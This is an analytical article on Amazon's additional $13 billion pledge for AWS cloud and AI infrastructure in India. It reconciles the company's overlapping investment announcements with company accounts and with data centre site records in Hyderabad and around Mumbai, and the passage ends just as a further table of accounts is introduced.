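# Amazon's additional $13 billion pledge for AI and cloud infrastructure in India

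## The June 2026 announcement and what the money is for

On 25 June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi and announced that the company planned to invest a further $13 billion in artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud infrastructure in India by 2030. The money is for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing, storage and AI services over the internet. Amazon said it would add data centre capacity in Mumbai and Hyderabad, where AWS already operates.

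Amazon gave several overlapping figures that day. The extra $13 billion raises its planned spending on cloud and AI infrastructure in India between 2026 and 2030 to more than $21 billion, so at least about $8 billion was already planned. That spending is part of the $48 billion Amazon plans to invest over the same five years in all its Indian businesses, including its online shop, delivery network and video service. Amazon had announced $35 billion of the $48 billion in 2025, and the new pledge makes up the rest. Jassy also counts about $40 billion invested since 2010, which brings the total for 2010 to 2030 to more than $88 billion.

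Modi replied the same day in a post on X, which PMIndia (2026), the prime minister's official website, reprints. He welcomed "Amazon's record $48 billion investment in India" and said that it would create opportunities for young people and showed the world's growing interest in investing in the country. Amazon had announced nearly three quarters of that total the year before. ANI's *Amazon Invests $48 Billion in India by 2030* (2026), a news agency report, quotes Jassy as raising the earlier sum "to an incremental USD 48 billion", although $48 billion was the total and the increment was $13 billion.

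The meeting was part of Jassy's first trip to India as chief executive. Amazon (2026) also lists meetings with start-up founders, the heads of large Indian companies and Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister of Maharashtra, the state that contains Mumbai. *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI*, a Reuters report (V and Khushi, 2026), compares Amazon's pledge with commitments of $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google. All three companies are hyperscalers, firms that run cloud data centres at very large scale.

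Amazon describes the pledge loosely, saying it "plans to invest" the money to "expand and support" infrastructure. Expanding suggests capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as land, buildings and chips. Supporting could also include operating expenditure, meaning recurring bills for electricity, maintenance and wages. Amazon does not say how it divides the sum between the two, or give a yearly schedule, a number of buildings or an amount of electrical capacity. Jassy was slightly less specific about the purpose in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC-TV18, *Amazon Doubles Down On India* (2026), where he said the extra money would be "largely AWS and cloud and AI".

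### What AWS rents out, and from where

A company that needs a database, or a thousand processors for a week, can rent them from AWS and pay for what it uses instead of buying and housing its own machines. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists services ranging from computing and storage to data analysis, security and machine learning. These services run on physical machines, and for many of them customers can choose where those machines are located.

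They do so by picking a Region, AWS's term for a cluster of data centres in one area. AWS has 39 Regions worldwide. Each contains at least three Availability Zones, and a zone is one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and physical security. A Region's zones are many kilometres apart but within 100 kilometres of one another, and dedicated fibre links them. They are far enough apart that a flood or power cut at one should leave the others running, but close enough that a bank can write every transaction to two zones at the same time and lose nothing if one fails.

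AWS has two Regions in India. Mumbai opened in June 2016, and Amazon announced Hyderabad in November 2022 (Amazon, 2022). AWS lists three Availability Zones in each, which means at least six data centres and perhaps many more, since a zone can hold several. The June pledge pays for more capacity in these two Regions, not for a third. Its effect will therefore be larger sites, newer chips and shorter waits for scarce machines, which are harder to see from outside than a new Region.

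A cloud data centre starts as land with access to a large electricity supply. The operator puts up one or more buildings there and connects them to the grid through substations and transformers, with batteries and generators to take over when the grid fails. The buildings hold rows of computers called servers. Nearly all the electricity the servers draw ends up as heat, so the buildings also need a cooling plant that runs constantly. Cables and switches connect the servers to one another, and fibre connects the buildings to outside networks.

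AI work changes the proportions because it needs servers packed with specialised chips that perform many calculations at once. These chips have to exchange results constantly because the largest models are too big to fit on a single chip. On 28 August 2026, AWS began renting out a type of server in Hyderabad that holds eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 2.1 terabytes of fast memory on the chips and another 4 terabytes beside them (AWS, 2026). It can exchange data with neighbouring servers at 6.4 terabits a second, and AWS offers it for training and running models with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This equipment also ages faster than the building around it, so some of what Amazon buys in 2026 may need replacing soon after the pledge ends.

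In April 2026 Jassy told Amazon's shareholders that AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear well before they bring in revenue, and that faster growth means more such spending in the short term. He repeated the point to CNBC-TV18 on the day of the pledge, adding that he expected revenue to grow faster than capital expenditure within "a couple years". If he is right, heavy spending in India now is a normal part of growing a cloud business. If demand falls short, Amazon can most easily shrink the later stages, because a company can buy a site and put up a shell before ordering the servers to fill it.

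### Trainium, Bedrock and data kept in India

Amazon says the two Regions give customers access to "high-performance Trainium chips", to the Bedrock service and to storage within India. Customers already had some access to each before June 2026, but what they could get differed among the three.

Trainium is an AI chip that Amazon designed as an alternative to buying from Nvidia. AWS made the first generation generally available in October 2022, claiming savings of up to 50% over comparable GPU servers (AWS, 2022). The second followed in December 2024, at first only in Ohio (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available*, 2024). By February 2026, Amazon was reporting that customers were regularly using a third.

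India appears to be some way behind that. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a guide to reserving AI servers for days or weeks at a time, lists the chips customers can book in each Region. In early September 2026 it listed first-generation Trainium, a chip from 2022, in Mumbai and no Trainium in Hyderabad. The list covers only this way of renting, so newer Trainium chips may be in use in India under other arrangements, including inside Amazon's own services.

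The same start-up would have done better with Nvidia. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)* (2026) announced servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips on 16 June, nine days before Jassy met Modi, and the Blackwell Ultra machines reached Hyderabad in August. Amazon must have paid for the Mumbai servers from earlier budgets, and probably the Hyderabad ones too, given how long such equipment takes to order and install, so neither launch shows that it has begun to spend the $13 billion.

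Bedrock lets customers use AI models without handling a server. A customer sends a request, such as a contract to summarise, and Bedrock passes it to a model from Amazon or another developer, such as Anthropic, and returns the answer. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Bedrock has been generally available in Mumbai since May 2024 (Amazon, 2024), two years before the pledge, so the new money can add capacity and perhaps more models there, but not first access. Amazon said in its February results that second-generation Trainium handles most of Bedrock's inference worldwide. An Indian company using Bedrock may therefore have been using these newer chips for some time without renting one, though quite possibly on a machine in another country.

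That possibility matters for Amazon's June statement that customers can "securely store their data within India", a promise of data residency (keeping data physically within a given country). A model may still process a document outside India even if the document is stored in Mumbai. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a routing option that can send a request to any supported commercial Region in the world with available capacity. AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock* explains that later Claude models came to Indian customers the same way, and presents the use of worldwide capacity as an advantage. It is an advantage for many customers, but it rules out the service for a bank or ministry whose rules forbid sending personal data abroad.

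AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), published on 18 August, after the pledge, announced an option that keeps requests to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, inside the country by routing them only between Indian Regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* reports that Anthropic said the same month that Claude would follow "in the coming weeks" and named banks, insurers and public agencies as intended customers. According to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*, local processing does not by itself make a customer's system lawful under Indian data protection or industry rules.

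The more Indian customers insist on local processing, the more machines AWS needs in the country to provide the same service. A request that has to stay in India must wait if the chips in Mumbai and Hyderabad are busy, while one that can be processed anywhere could use an idle chip in Oregon.

Amazon claims that hundreds of thousands of Indian companies, start-ups and public bodies already build or run AI systems on AWS. Two of the customers it names are public bodies: the National Health Authority, which runs the government's health insurance scheme, and Government e-Marketplace, the website through which public bodies buy goods and services. The private customers it names include Axis Bank, HDFC Bank, Apollo Tyres, the delivery company Delhivery and the tutoring company Physics Wallah. Amazon does not say how much computing any of them uses, or whether any has agreed to buy more.

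### Warehouses, delivery stations and Sammaan

Amazon's statement of 25 June also covers plans unrelated to data centres. The company plans to open more than 20 fulfilment centres (warehouses where staff pack orders) and over 100 delivery stations across India in 2026, many of them to speed up deliveries in smaller cities. These belong to the retail side of the $48 billion, which comes to less than $27 billion after subtracting the cloud money. Amazon's 2030 targets apply to the company as a whole. They are to support 3.8 million jobs, reach $80 billion in cumulative online exports, and bring AI benefits or teaching to 15 million small businesses and 4 million pupils in government schools. Amazon does not say how much of any target depends on the extra $13 billion.

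Amazon also introduced Sammaan, a welfare programme for the people who deliver its parcels. It offers scholarships for their children, insurance, road safety measures and help with claiming government benefits. PPC Land (2026) notes that the name is Hindi for respect or honour, and that Amazon's deliveries in India rely heavily on independent workers, who may lack the protections of formal employment. The launch came around Jassy's visit on 24 June to a small warehouse for Amazon Now, the company's rapid delivery service. ITLN's *Amazon to expand Now to 300 cities, launches Sammaan Programme* reported it together with that service's expansion.

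Amazon will fund part of Sammaan separately, from the ₹2,800 crore (about $300 million) it set aside in April 2026 for its delivery operations and worker welfare. Some of Sammaan's measures were not new either. Amazon (2026) had announced on 8 May that it would expand its Ashray centres, air-conditioned rest stops open to any company's drivers, and it had widened health cover for 90,000 delivery workers the same month. These sums are small beside $13 billion, but because Amazon included earlier promises in a later announcement, adding up its figures could count some money twice.

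### What a pledge is evidence of

Jassy's announcement is good evidence of what Amazon intended in June 2026, or of what it wanted India's government and its own customers to believe it intended. He gave the prime minister the figure in public, so falling far short would be awkward, particularly because Amazon needs the government's goodwill for its retail business as well as its data centres. That puts some pressure on Amazon to spend the money, but its statement mentions no contract obliging it to do so and no penalty if it does not. The Next Web's *Amazon to invest an extra $13bn in Indian cloud and AI* (2026) calls the company's social targets "easier to announce than to audit" and points out that companies often revise large pledges as conditions change.

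The $13 billion figure alone doesn't show whether Amazon would have spent the money in India anyway under an earlier promise, whether it will spend the money by 2030, or how much will stay in India after Amazon pays for imported chips. It also doesn't show what Indians will gain in usable computing, jobs and tax revenue, or how that compares with the land, electricity and water the data centres use. Some of this can be checked against Amazon's earlier announcements, company accounts, building permits, the terms Indian states have agreed to, and readings from the sites.

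## What Amazon's own announcements add up to

Between November 2022 and June 2026, Amazon announced six plans to invest in India. It also published a figure for what AWS had already spent there. Adding these sums would count some money twice, because several cover the same spending and the company-wide totals include money for AWS.

| Announced | Sum | What it covers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
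| November 2022 | $4.4 billion by 2030 | Hyderabad Region | Apparently part of the $12.7 billion |
| May 2023 | $3.7 billion, 2016 to 2022 | Mumbai Region, already spent | Separate from the $12.7 billion |
| May 2023 | $12.7 billion by 2030 | AWS infrastructure across India | Apparently includes the $4.4 billion |
| June 2023 | $26 billion by 2030 | All Amazon businesses | Includes $11 billion already spent |
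| January 2025 | $8.3 billion by 2030 | Mumbai Region, in Maharashtra | Part of the $12.7 billion |
| December 2025 | $35 billion, 2026 to 2030 | All Amazon businesses | Includes about $8 billion for AWS |
| June 2026 | $13 billion by 2030 | AWS infrastructure across India | On top of the $35 billion |

The five sums for AWS alone add up to $42.1 billion. This total counts $12.7 billion twice, because the plans for Hyderabad and Maharashtra together make up the national plan of May 2023.

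### How the cloud plans fit together

When Amazon opened the Hyderabad Region in November 2022, it planned to invest about $4.4 billion (₹36,300 crore, where a crore is 10 million) there by 2030. Six months later, Amazon (2023) announced a plan to invest $12.7 billion (₹105,600 crore) across India by 2030. AWS had already invested $3.7 billion in Mumbai between 2016 and 2022, which brought the total to $16.4 billion. Amazon did not say in May 2023 whether the $12.7 billion included the Hyderabad money.

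On 22 January 2025, Amazon (2025) announced $8.3 billion for the Mumbai Region and described it as part of the $12.7 billion. The remaining $4.4 billion matches the Hyderabad figure. The rupee sums agree too, since ₹105,600 crore less ₹36,300 crore is ₹69,300 crore, or $8.3 billion at the exchange rate Amazon used in 2023. So only about $8.3 billion of the May 2023 plan was new when Amazon announced it, and none of the January 2025 money was. The new information in January was Maharashtra's share and that the state's government had signed a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intent, usually not legally binding) with AWS.

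On 4 December that year, Amazon (2025) said it was "on track" to invest the $12.7 billion, and dated the original plan to May 2023. The next day, Business Today's *Amazon pledges billions to boost AI access* (2025) reported the sum under a line about Amazon India's "new investment plan", although the plan was two and a half years old.

### Fifteen billion more, or six and a half

The company-wide totals are harder to follow. On 23 June 2023 Jassy met Modi in Washington and told him that Amazon would invest $26 billion in India by 2030. Amazon (2023) described this as an additional $15 billion over seven years, as did Reuters' *Amazon commits to $15 billion India investment*. An updated Reuters story, *Amazon raises investment in India to $26 billion by 2030* (Kalra and Nidumolu, 2023), put the new money at $6.5 billion.

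Both figures come from subtracting different amounts from $26 billion. Jassy had said that Amazon had already invested $11 billion in India, as NDTV's *Amazon Plans To Invest $15 Billion More In India* (2023) reported. Subtracting that leaves $15 billion still to spend. Kalra and Nidumolu instead subtracted what Amazon had already promised: $12.9 billion for AWS, which is the $12.7 billion plan at a slightly different exchange rate, and an earlier $6.5 billion, mostly for the online shop. That leaves about $6.5 billion in newly announced investment.

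Even that may be too high. The $26 billion includes past spending, so it presumably includes the $3.7 billion AWS had spent in Mumbai by 2022, which Kalra and Nidumolu did not subtract. Subtracting that too leaves about $3 billion. Alternatively, subtracting the $12.7 billion for AWS from the $15 billion still to be spent leaves $2.3 billion for everything else Amazon does in India. These are estimates, because Jassy gave no breakdown, but the June announcement probably added $2 billion or $3 billion to what AWS had announced in May, rather than $15 billion.

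In June 2026 Amazon made this mistake easier to avoid by naming the $35 billion as its starting point, but that doesn't show how much of the $35 billion was itself new.

### The $8 billion already in the December plan

Amazon (2025) did not say how much of the $35 billion it announced on 10 December would go to AWS. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest $35B in India by 2030* (2025) suggested that some of the money might go to data centres, but based this only on the words "all its businesses". The AWS share, about $8 billion, could be calculated only six months later, from the total of more than $21 billion that Amazon gave with the June pledge.

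That $8 billion is probably the unspent part of the $12.7 billion plan from 2023. If so, AWS spent about $4.7 billion under that plan from 2023 to 2025. Amazon has not confirmed this inference.

The 2023 plan also ran to 2030, so the $21 billion that Amazon calls its total should include whatever AWS had not spent from that plan by the end of 2025. If all of the $13 billion is new, the unspent money has to fit within the other $8 billion, which requires AWS to have spent about $4.7 billion by then. If it had spent much less, either some of the $13 billion had been announced before or Amazon has dropped part of the 2023 plan. If it had spent more, some of the $8 billion would have been new in December. The figures are rounded, and "more than $21 billion" could mean nearly $22 billion, in which case spending of $3.7 billion would be enough.

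Company accounts offer a rough test. Tofler's *Amazon Data Services India Private Limited* reproduces figures from the accounts of the company that runs AWS's Indian data centres. They do not directly give its yearly spending on buildings and equipment, but the rise in the value of its fixed assets plus depreciation, the amount written off older assets, gives an estimate. Amazon also counts operating expenditure as investment, so the estimate below includes staff and other running costs.

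| ₹ crore | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in fixed assets | 1,804 | 9,478 |
| Depreciation | 3,471 | 4,545 |
| Staff and other running costs | 2,195 | 2,828 |
| Estimated spending | 7,470 | 16,850 |

Spending over the two years totals about ₹24,300 crore, or $2.9 billion. At the same average rate, the three years from 2023 to 2025 would total about $4.4 billion. A slightly more careful estimate is $4.7 billion, which uses the previous year's accounts for the first three months of 2023 and assumes that spending from April to December 2025 continued at the pace of the year before.

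The match is remarkably close, probably partly by luck. The last nine months are a guess, because the latest balance sheet listed in Infyner's *Amazon Data Services India Private Limited* is for March 2025. The estimate ignores any equipment the company sold, and AWS may pay for some things through other companies. The starting date is also uncertain. An AWS (2023) infographic gives the plan's period as 2022 to 2030, so Amazon may also be counting some of what it spent on Hyderabad before the Region opened. In that case, AWS had used up more than $4.7 billion by the end of 2025, and a little of the $8 billion was new in December.

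Amazon may also have calculated the $8 billion without using spending records, since spreading the $12.7 billion evenly over 2023 to 2030 leaves $7.9 billion for the last five years. But the accounts are a separate source, and they show actual spending close to that even pace. Most likely, the $13 billion is additional to everything Amazon had announced for AWS in India, but about $8 billion of December's "additional" $35 billion was not new.

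It would also mean much faster spending, since $21 billion over five years averages $4.2 billion a year. AWS spent about $2 billion in the year to March 2025, by the estimate above, and less than half that the year before.

Together, the announcements are better evidence of Amazon's intentions than the June pledge alone, because the AWS figures are consistent. Sums published more than two years apart agree to the nearest $100 million, and no later plan cuts an earlier one. Amazon also has some record of reaching its targets, at least by its own count. In 2020 it promised to enable $10 billion of exports from India by 2025. By June 2023 its stated target was $20 billion, which it says it reached.

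Amazon's announcements are much weaker evidence of actual spending. The $3.7 billion figure for 2016 to 2022 covers money spent, but when Amazon called its $12.7 billion plan "on track" in December 2025, it did not say how much of that it had spent. AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the $40 billion that all of Amazon has invested since 2010, but no separate figure for AWS.

### What Amazon counts as investment

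Amazon uses "investment" in infrastructure more broadly than most people would, to include running costs as well as buildings and machines. Its $3.7 billion for Mumbai includes both capital and operating expenditure, meaning the cost of "constructing, maintaining, and operating" the data centres. The $4.4 billion for Hyderabad covers construction, continuing utility and facility costs, and goods and services from local businesses. On this definition, the monthly electricity bills for a data centre that opened in 2016 still count as investment in India.

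In the two years to March 2025, running costs made up about a fifth of the estimated spending. At the same share of the $21 billion, about $4 billion would pay for running data centres and the rest would go on land, buildings and equipment. That running-cost share could fall if AWS buys a lot of expensive AI servers, or rise as those servers use more electricity.

The $40 billion figure for the whole company uses an even broader definition. It comes from a report by Keystone Strategy, an economic consulting firm, and includes employees' pay as well as warehouses, transport networks, data centres and technology development.

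This probably explains an odd jump in Amazon's figures. In June 2023 Jassy put Amazon's investment in India so far at $11 billion. In December 2025 Amazon put it at nearly $40 billion, without mentioning the earlier figure. If both figures measured the same thing, Amazon would have spent nearly $29 billion in 30 months, when it had just planned to spend $15 billion over seven years, and would have passed its $26 billion target for 2030 five years early. It is much more likely that Keystone counted a great deal that Jassy had left out, most obviously pay.

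Amazon does not define what the $48 billion includes. It comes closest in a post about the $35 billion, which it says will "strengthen our growing talent pool" and pay for designing and building warehouses, data centres and other facilities. Strengthening a talent pool could mean paying salaries, training people or both. Amazon also calls the money "long-term capital" in that post, which would be an unusual term for wages.

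The $48 billion appears to include pay. Amazon adds it to the $40 billion already invested to reach its total of $88 billion for 2010 to 2030, and that sum only makes sense if both parts count the same things. If they do, part of the $48 billion will pay the wages of people who already work for Amazon in India. Those wages are worth having, but Amazon would have paid many of them without any pledge. The $13 billion should include less spending on wages, because it is for infrastructure and data centres employ few people for their cost. In the year to March 2025, the data centre company spent an estimated ₹16,850 crore, of which only ₹206 crore went on staff.

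Investment in this sense does not have to come from abroad, either. Amazon's total includes wages, so it does not measure how much money the company has brought into India, though Amazon, citing Keystone, calls itself the country's largest foreign investor. Share capital at Amazon Data Services India grew by about ₹10,200 crore in the two years to March 2025, roughly half of the ₹19,300 crore the company appears to have spent on fixed assets. Its operating earnings over the same period were about ₹10,400 crore, so it could pay for much of its expansion itself.

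### Goyal's objection

Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, has argued that some of Amazon's investment does little more than cover its losses. He first made the point in January 2020, when Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to New Delhi and promised $1 billion to help small businesses go digital. Fortune (2020) reported that this would raise Amazon's commitment to India to about $6.5 billion. Goyal replied that if Amazon loses a billion dollars a year, "then they jolly well have to finance that billion dollars", and that the company was doing India no great favour.

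Goyal repeated the argument in August 2024. According to Outlook Business' *Why Piyush Goyal is Concerned About the Growth of E-Commerce Market*, he cited a yearly loss of ₹6,000 crore (about $700 million) and said it sounded like predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out competitors. Indian rules allow Amazon to run a marketplace for other sellers but not to sell its own stock to consumers, so he asked what the loss had been for. Kalra and Acharya, covering the speech for Reuters, noted that he offered no evidence that Amazon had used its investments to cover losses.

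Amazon did not respond to a request for comment. It denies wrongdoing in an Indian antitrust investigation. In 2021, when Reuters reported that Amazon had favoured a few sellers and used them to bypass India's foreign investment laws, the company said it was confident that it complied with local law and that it gave no seller preferential treatment. Neither response addresses Goyal's point about losses.

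Mondal (2024), in *Amazon hurting small retailers*, reports that Amazon Seller Services, the company behind the Indian marketplace, lost ₹4,854 crore in the year to March 2023 and ₹3,649 crore the year before. The larger loss is about $600 million, which is less than Goyal claimed, although he may have been including other Amazon companies. Somebody has to replace that cash, and Goyal is right that if the parent company sends it from abroad, the transfer can count as foreign investment even though it pays for last year's discounts and delivery costs. But the losses don't prove that the prices were predatory, since a young retail network can lose money for years while it builds warehouses and finds customers.

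The objection has weakened since he made it. In the year to March 2025, the marketplace company's loss fell 89% to ₹374 crore and its revenue rose 19% to ₹30,139 crore, according to Abrar in *Amazon Seller Services revenue rises 19% as losses narrow sharply*.

The objection also doesn't fit the $13 billion well. Amazon Data Services India was profitable in each of the five years to March 2025, and its annual profit rose from ₹131 crore to ₹771 crore, so it had no losses for new money to cover. The objection is stronger for the part of the $48 billion that Amazon plans to spend outside AWS, which is less than $27 billion. Amazon has opened more than 100 small warehouses for its rapid delivery service in Mumbai, Delhi and Bengaluru, and it planned hundreds more to compete for market share. If that competition pushes retail losses back up, some of the promised investment could again go towards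 covering them.

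## What spending and site records show so far

On 15 July 2026, twenty days after Jassy met Modi, AWS broke ground on a new data centre at Bharat Future City, a town the Telangana government is developing on the outskirts of Hyderabad. The state's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, laid the foundation stone, according to ThePrint's *Telangana CM lays foundation for Amazon Data Centre* (2026).

Amazon described the expansion as part of the $48 billion, but gave no cost, floor area or opening date for the building. Deccan Chronicle's *CM Revanth Reddy to Lay Foundation Stone for ₹60,000-Crore Amazon Data Centre* (2026) gives a rough timetable of 24 months for the first phase and the next decade for the rest. It puts the project on 202 acres at Bharat Future City and 98 acres at Chandanvelly, another site outside Hyderabad. If AWS keeps to that timetable, it will finish the first phase around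 July 2028 and have two and a half years of the pledge period left to fill the buildings and start more.

### Seven billion dollars over 14 years

Newspapers linked the ceremony to a much larger sum than one building is likely to cost. The News Minute linked it to the ₹60,000 crore (about $7 billion at the time) that AWS had promised Telangana at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Construction World's *Amazon Web to Invest Rs 600 Bn in Telangana for Expansion* quotes the state's Davos press release, which gives that sum for expanding AWS's data centres but no timeline for spending it.

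In December 2025 AWS and Telangana signed a framework agreement for about $7 billion over 14 years. This is almost certainly the Davos promise converted to dollars, since the sums match and Deccan Chronicle presents the agreement as the next step after Davos. However, Tech Observer's *AWS plans $7 billion data centre expansion in Telangana over 14 years* quotes an official statement calling the expansion "newly announced". The December agreement added the 14-year period. The state also undertook to help with infrastructure and regulatory clearances.

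If AWS spread the $7 billion evenly over 14 years, it would spend $500 million a year, or about $2.5 billion from 2026 to 2030. The other $4.5 billion would fall after the period of Amazon's pledge. AWS has published no yearly schedule, and it could instead spend heavily on the first phase and then pause, or build slowly until customers need the space.

At the ceremony, Reddy told Amazon's representatives that $7 billion over 14 years was "not sufficient" for his plans for the state's economy, and asked for ₹1 lakh crore (1 trillion rupees, or about $10.5 billion) by 2034. He also promised to meet Amazon officials every month to review progress. Amazon's statement on the ceremony does not mention the larger sum.

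If AWS spread its $7 billion Telangana commitment evenly over the agreement's term, the state would get about 12% of the $21 billion. Maharashtra's memorandum covers another $8.3 billion, some of which AWS has probably spent. Even if AWS spent every dollar of both agreements between 2026 and 2030, the total would be $15.3 billion, nearly $6 billion short of the pledge. A large part of the pledge therefore has no published site or state, though Amazon could still spend it, because it can build without signing an agreement with a state.

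### Hyderabad against its 2030 plan

When Amazon opened its Hyderabad Region in November 2022, it planned to invest $4.4 billion there by 2030. Amazon says it had invested more than $1.3 billion by the end of 2025, or about 30% of the planned total. At an even pace, it would have invested about $1.7 billion by then.

That shortfall is modest, and there may not be one. The $4.4 billion includes running costs, whereas Amazon describes the $1.3 billion only as investment "in cloud infrastructure". If the $1.3 billion excludes running costs, and these are a fifth of the total, as they recently were across AWS's Indian data centre company, total spending would be about $1.6 billion, which is almost on schedule. But the $1.3 billion may include construction from before November 2022, which would make progress since then slower than it looks.

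If these figures are accurate, Amazon has to spend another $3.1 billion in Hyderabad by 2030 to keep its 2022 promise. Spreading the $7 billion Telangana agreement evenly over its term would provide only $2.5 billion of that. So the agreement may add nothing to Amazon's existing plans for Hyderabad before 2030, unless AWS spends much of the $7 billion early or treats it as separate from the older plan. The groundbreaking is good evidence that AWS is still building there, but it does little to show that the extra $13 billion has caused AWS to build more.

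### Land that Amazon chose in 2020

Amazon picked the site long before the state began to promote Bharat Future City. Data Center Map's *Amazon AWS HYD*, an industry directory entry, places the campus in the village of Meerkhanpet. Telangana's environmental authority approved an Amazon data centre there in early 2020. The Hindu reported at the time that Amazon proposed to spend ₹5,809 crore on the data centre, which would occupy 48 acres of the planned Hyderabad Pharma City industrial area. The authority also approved a second data centre, on 33 acres at Chandanvelly, for ₹5,821 crore. Together the two came to about $1.6 billion.

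Amazon built data centres after those approvals. Baxtel's *Amazon*, a page in another industry directory, lists one at Chandanvelly as built in 2022 and fully operational. The News Minute reports at least three Amazon data centres near Hyderabad, the minimum for a Region with three Availability Zones. Data Center Map lists the Meerkhanpet campus as planned but calls the new work there the second phase, which implies that an earlier phase already exists.

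Amazon took nearly six years to spend roughly what it had set out for Hyderabad in its first applications, longer than it took to put up the first buildings. It had spent $1.3 billion by the end of 2025, compared with the $1.6 billion it proposed in 2020, but the rupee fell in between, and the proposed ₹11,630 crore was worth only about $1.3 billion by 2025. That pace is respectable for a plan Amazon always meant to carry out in phases, but it is much slower than the June pledge requires.

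The Hans India's *Amazon to Set Up Two Data Centres in Telangana* reports that more than 90% of the investment in the 2020 plan was to go on computing and storage equipment, and less than a tenth on land, buildings and power supply. If the split at Bharat Future City is similar, AWS could construct the buildings for the whole first phase and still have most of its spending decisions ahead of it, because it buys servers last. Expensive AI chips would increase equipment's share further.

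### Thane, Taloja and Palava

Mumbai has probably received most of AWS's recent spending in India. The company accounts suggest that AWS spent about $4.7 billion across the country from 2023 to 2025. Even if AWS spent all of Hyderabad's $1.3 billion in those three years, about $3.4 billion, or 72%, would have gone elsewhere, and Mumbai is the only other Indian Region. Some of the Hyderabad money must have been spent before the Region opened, so Mumbai's share was probably higher.

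Fadnavis, Maharashtra's chief minister, met Jassy in Mumbai the day before the pledge. According to Prokerala's *Maha CM Fadnavis meets Amazon CEO Andy Jassy, discusses collaboration opportunities* (2026), he wrote afterwards that he was "glad to know about the progress" of projects under the $8.3 billion memorandum. Land purchases and planning applications are better evidence of that progress than his post.

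| Site | Land | Reported project cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandanvelly, Hyderabad | 33 acres in the 2020 approval | ₹5,821 crore | At least one data centre running |
| Meerkhanpet, Hyderabad | 48 acres in the 2020 approval | ₹5,809 crore | Groundbreaking in July 2026 |
| Thane, near Mumbai | 54 acres, bought in 2022 | About ₹47,000 crore | Site work begun; state review under way |
| Taloja, Navi Mumbai | 49 acres, bought in 2024 | About ₹4,000 crore | Application for environmental clearance |
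| Palava, near Navi Mumbai | 38 acres, bought in 2024 | None | Land purchase only |

The biggest project is in Thane, a city next to Mumbai. Amazon bought the land from the Kalpataru Group, a property developer, for ₹1,870 crore (about $230 million) in late 2022, and paid roughly ₹130 crore more in stamp duty, according to Baxtel. A purchase that large is a much firmer commitment than a memorandum. Amazon made it several months before announcing its $12.7 billion plan and more than two years before Maharashtra signed the memorandum, so neither can have prompted it. Baxtel expects the site to open in 2027, with expansions through 2028.

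An India Today report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026) puts the Thane project at ₹47,000 crore, or about $5 billion, and mentions nearly 190 diesel generator sets. The project would account for about 60% of Maharashtra's $8.3 billion. If the estimate is right and AWS completes the project by 2030, it could also account for nearly a quarter of the $21 billion.

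Work on the Thane site was under way before the June pledge. Amazon says it has environmental clearance and has published the supporting documents on PARIVESH, the Indian government's environmental portal. It has set up its own high-voltage substation and has a permit to fell 239 trees and replant another 77. It reported on the replanting to the city on 27 May 2026, four weeks before Jassy came to Delhi. This suggests that Amazon intends to build, but under a plan that predates the pledge.

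Permits have not ended the dispute over the data centre project in Thane. Hundreds of residents protested in July over its expected effects on water, electricity, noise and air, and in mid-October the state government appointed a committee to study its impact, led by Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission. Prokerala's *Sanjay Raut urges CM Fadnavis to freeze Thane data centre project* (2026) reports that on 21 October Raut, an opposition member of parliament, demanded an immediate freeze and asked the state to clarify which of the project's permissions were still valid and which had lapsed. Three days later, Raut's party colleague Aditya Thackeray asked Chief Minister Fadnavis to hold the project back until the committee reports, according to Shrivastava's *Aditya Thackeray Seeks Stay On Amazon Data Centre* (2026).

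Fadnavis seems unlikely to stop it. On 28 October he defended data centres at a conference, saying that people "pick up the negative aspect very fast" and that the state would prepare answers to common questions (Dodmani, 2026, *Maharashtra Preparing FAQs On Data Centres, Educating People On Their Benefits*). But the committee could recommend changes that delay the work or make it more expensive, and Thane is a large enough part of Maharashtra's plan that a long delay would matter.

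AWS has applied for environmental clearance for six buildings at Taloja. Four are seven-storey data centres with a combined capacity of 473 megawatts, and the other two would house electrical and water equipment. AWS bought the plot in late 2024 for ₹450 crore. It bought the land at Palava in December 2024.

Amazon's Mumbai data centres used 624,518 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 71 megawatts, according to leaked company data in SourceMaterial's *‘Dirty Energy Empire’*. Taloja alone could be several times the size of everything Amazon was running in Mumbai in 2023, though the comparison is loose because data centres rarely run at full capacity and take years to fill. An application on that scale fits a company planning to spend much faster, and it is the best physical sign that the June figure was not just chosen for a meeting with the prime minister. However,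 AWS had bought the land 18 months earlier, so Taloja too may belong to an older plan.

The project costs in these records are much less reliable than the acreages. Thane and Taloja occupy plots of similar size, yet Thane's reported cost is nearly 12 times Taloja's. Differences between the buildings can't plausibly explain this gap. Taloja's ₹4,000 crore must leave out the servers, and probably much of the other equipment, while the estimate for Thane presumably includes them. Adding up the reported costs of Amazon's sites therefore can't show whether they reach $21 billion.

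Land records also leave out the space Amazon rents. SourceMaterial found that colocation sites, where a company installs its own machines in another company's data centre, provide about a fifth of Amazon's computing power worldwide. It describes Amazon's facilities in Mumbai as easy to overlook. AWS could meet part of its pledge by renting more of this space without buying land.

### Money through the data centre company

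The accounts of Amazon Data Services India don't separate Mumbai from Hyderabad, but they show when AWS was building. As before, the table estimates each year's spending on fixed assets by adding depreciation to the rise in their value. The figures to March 2024 come from Tofler.

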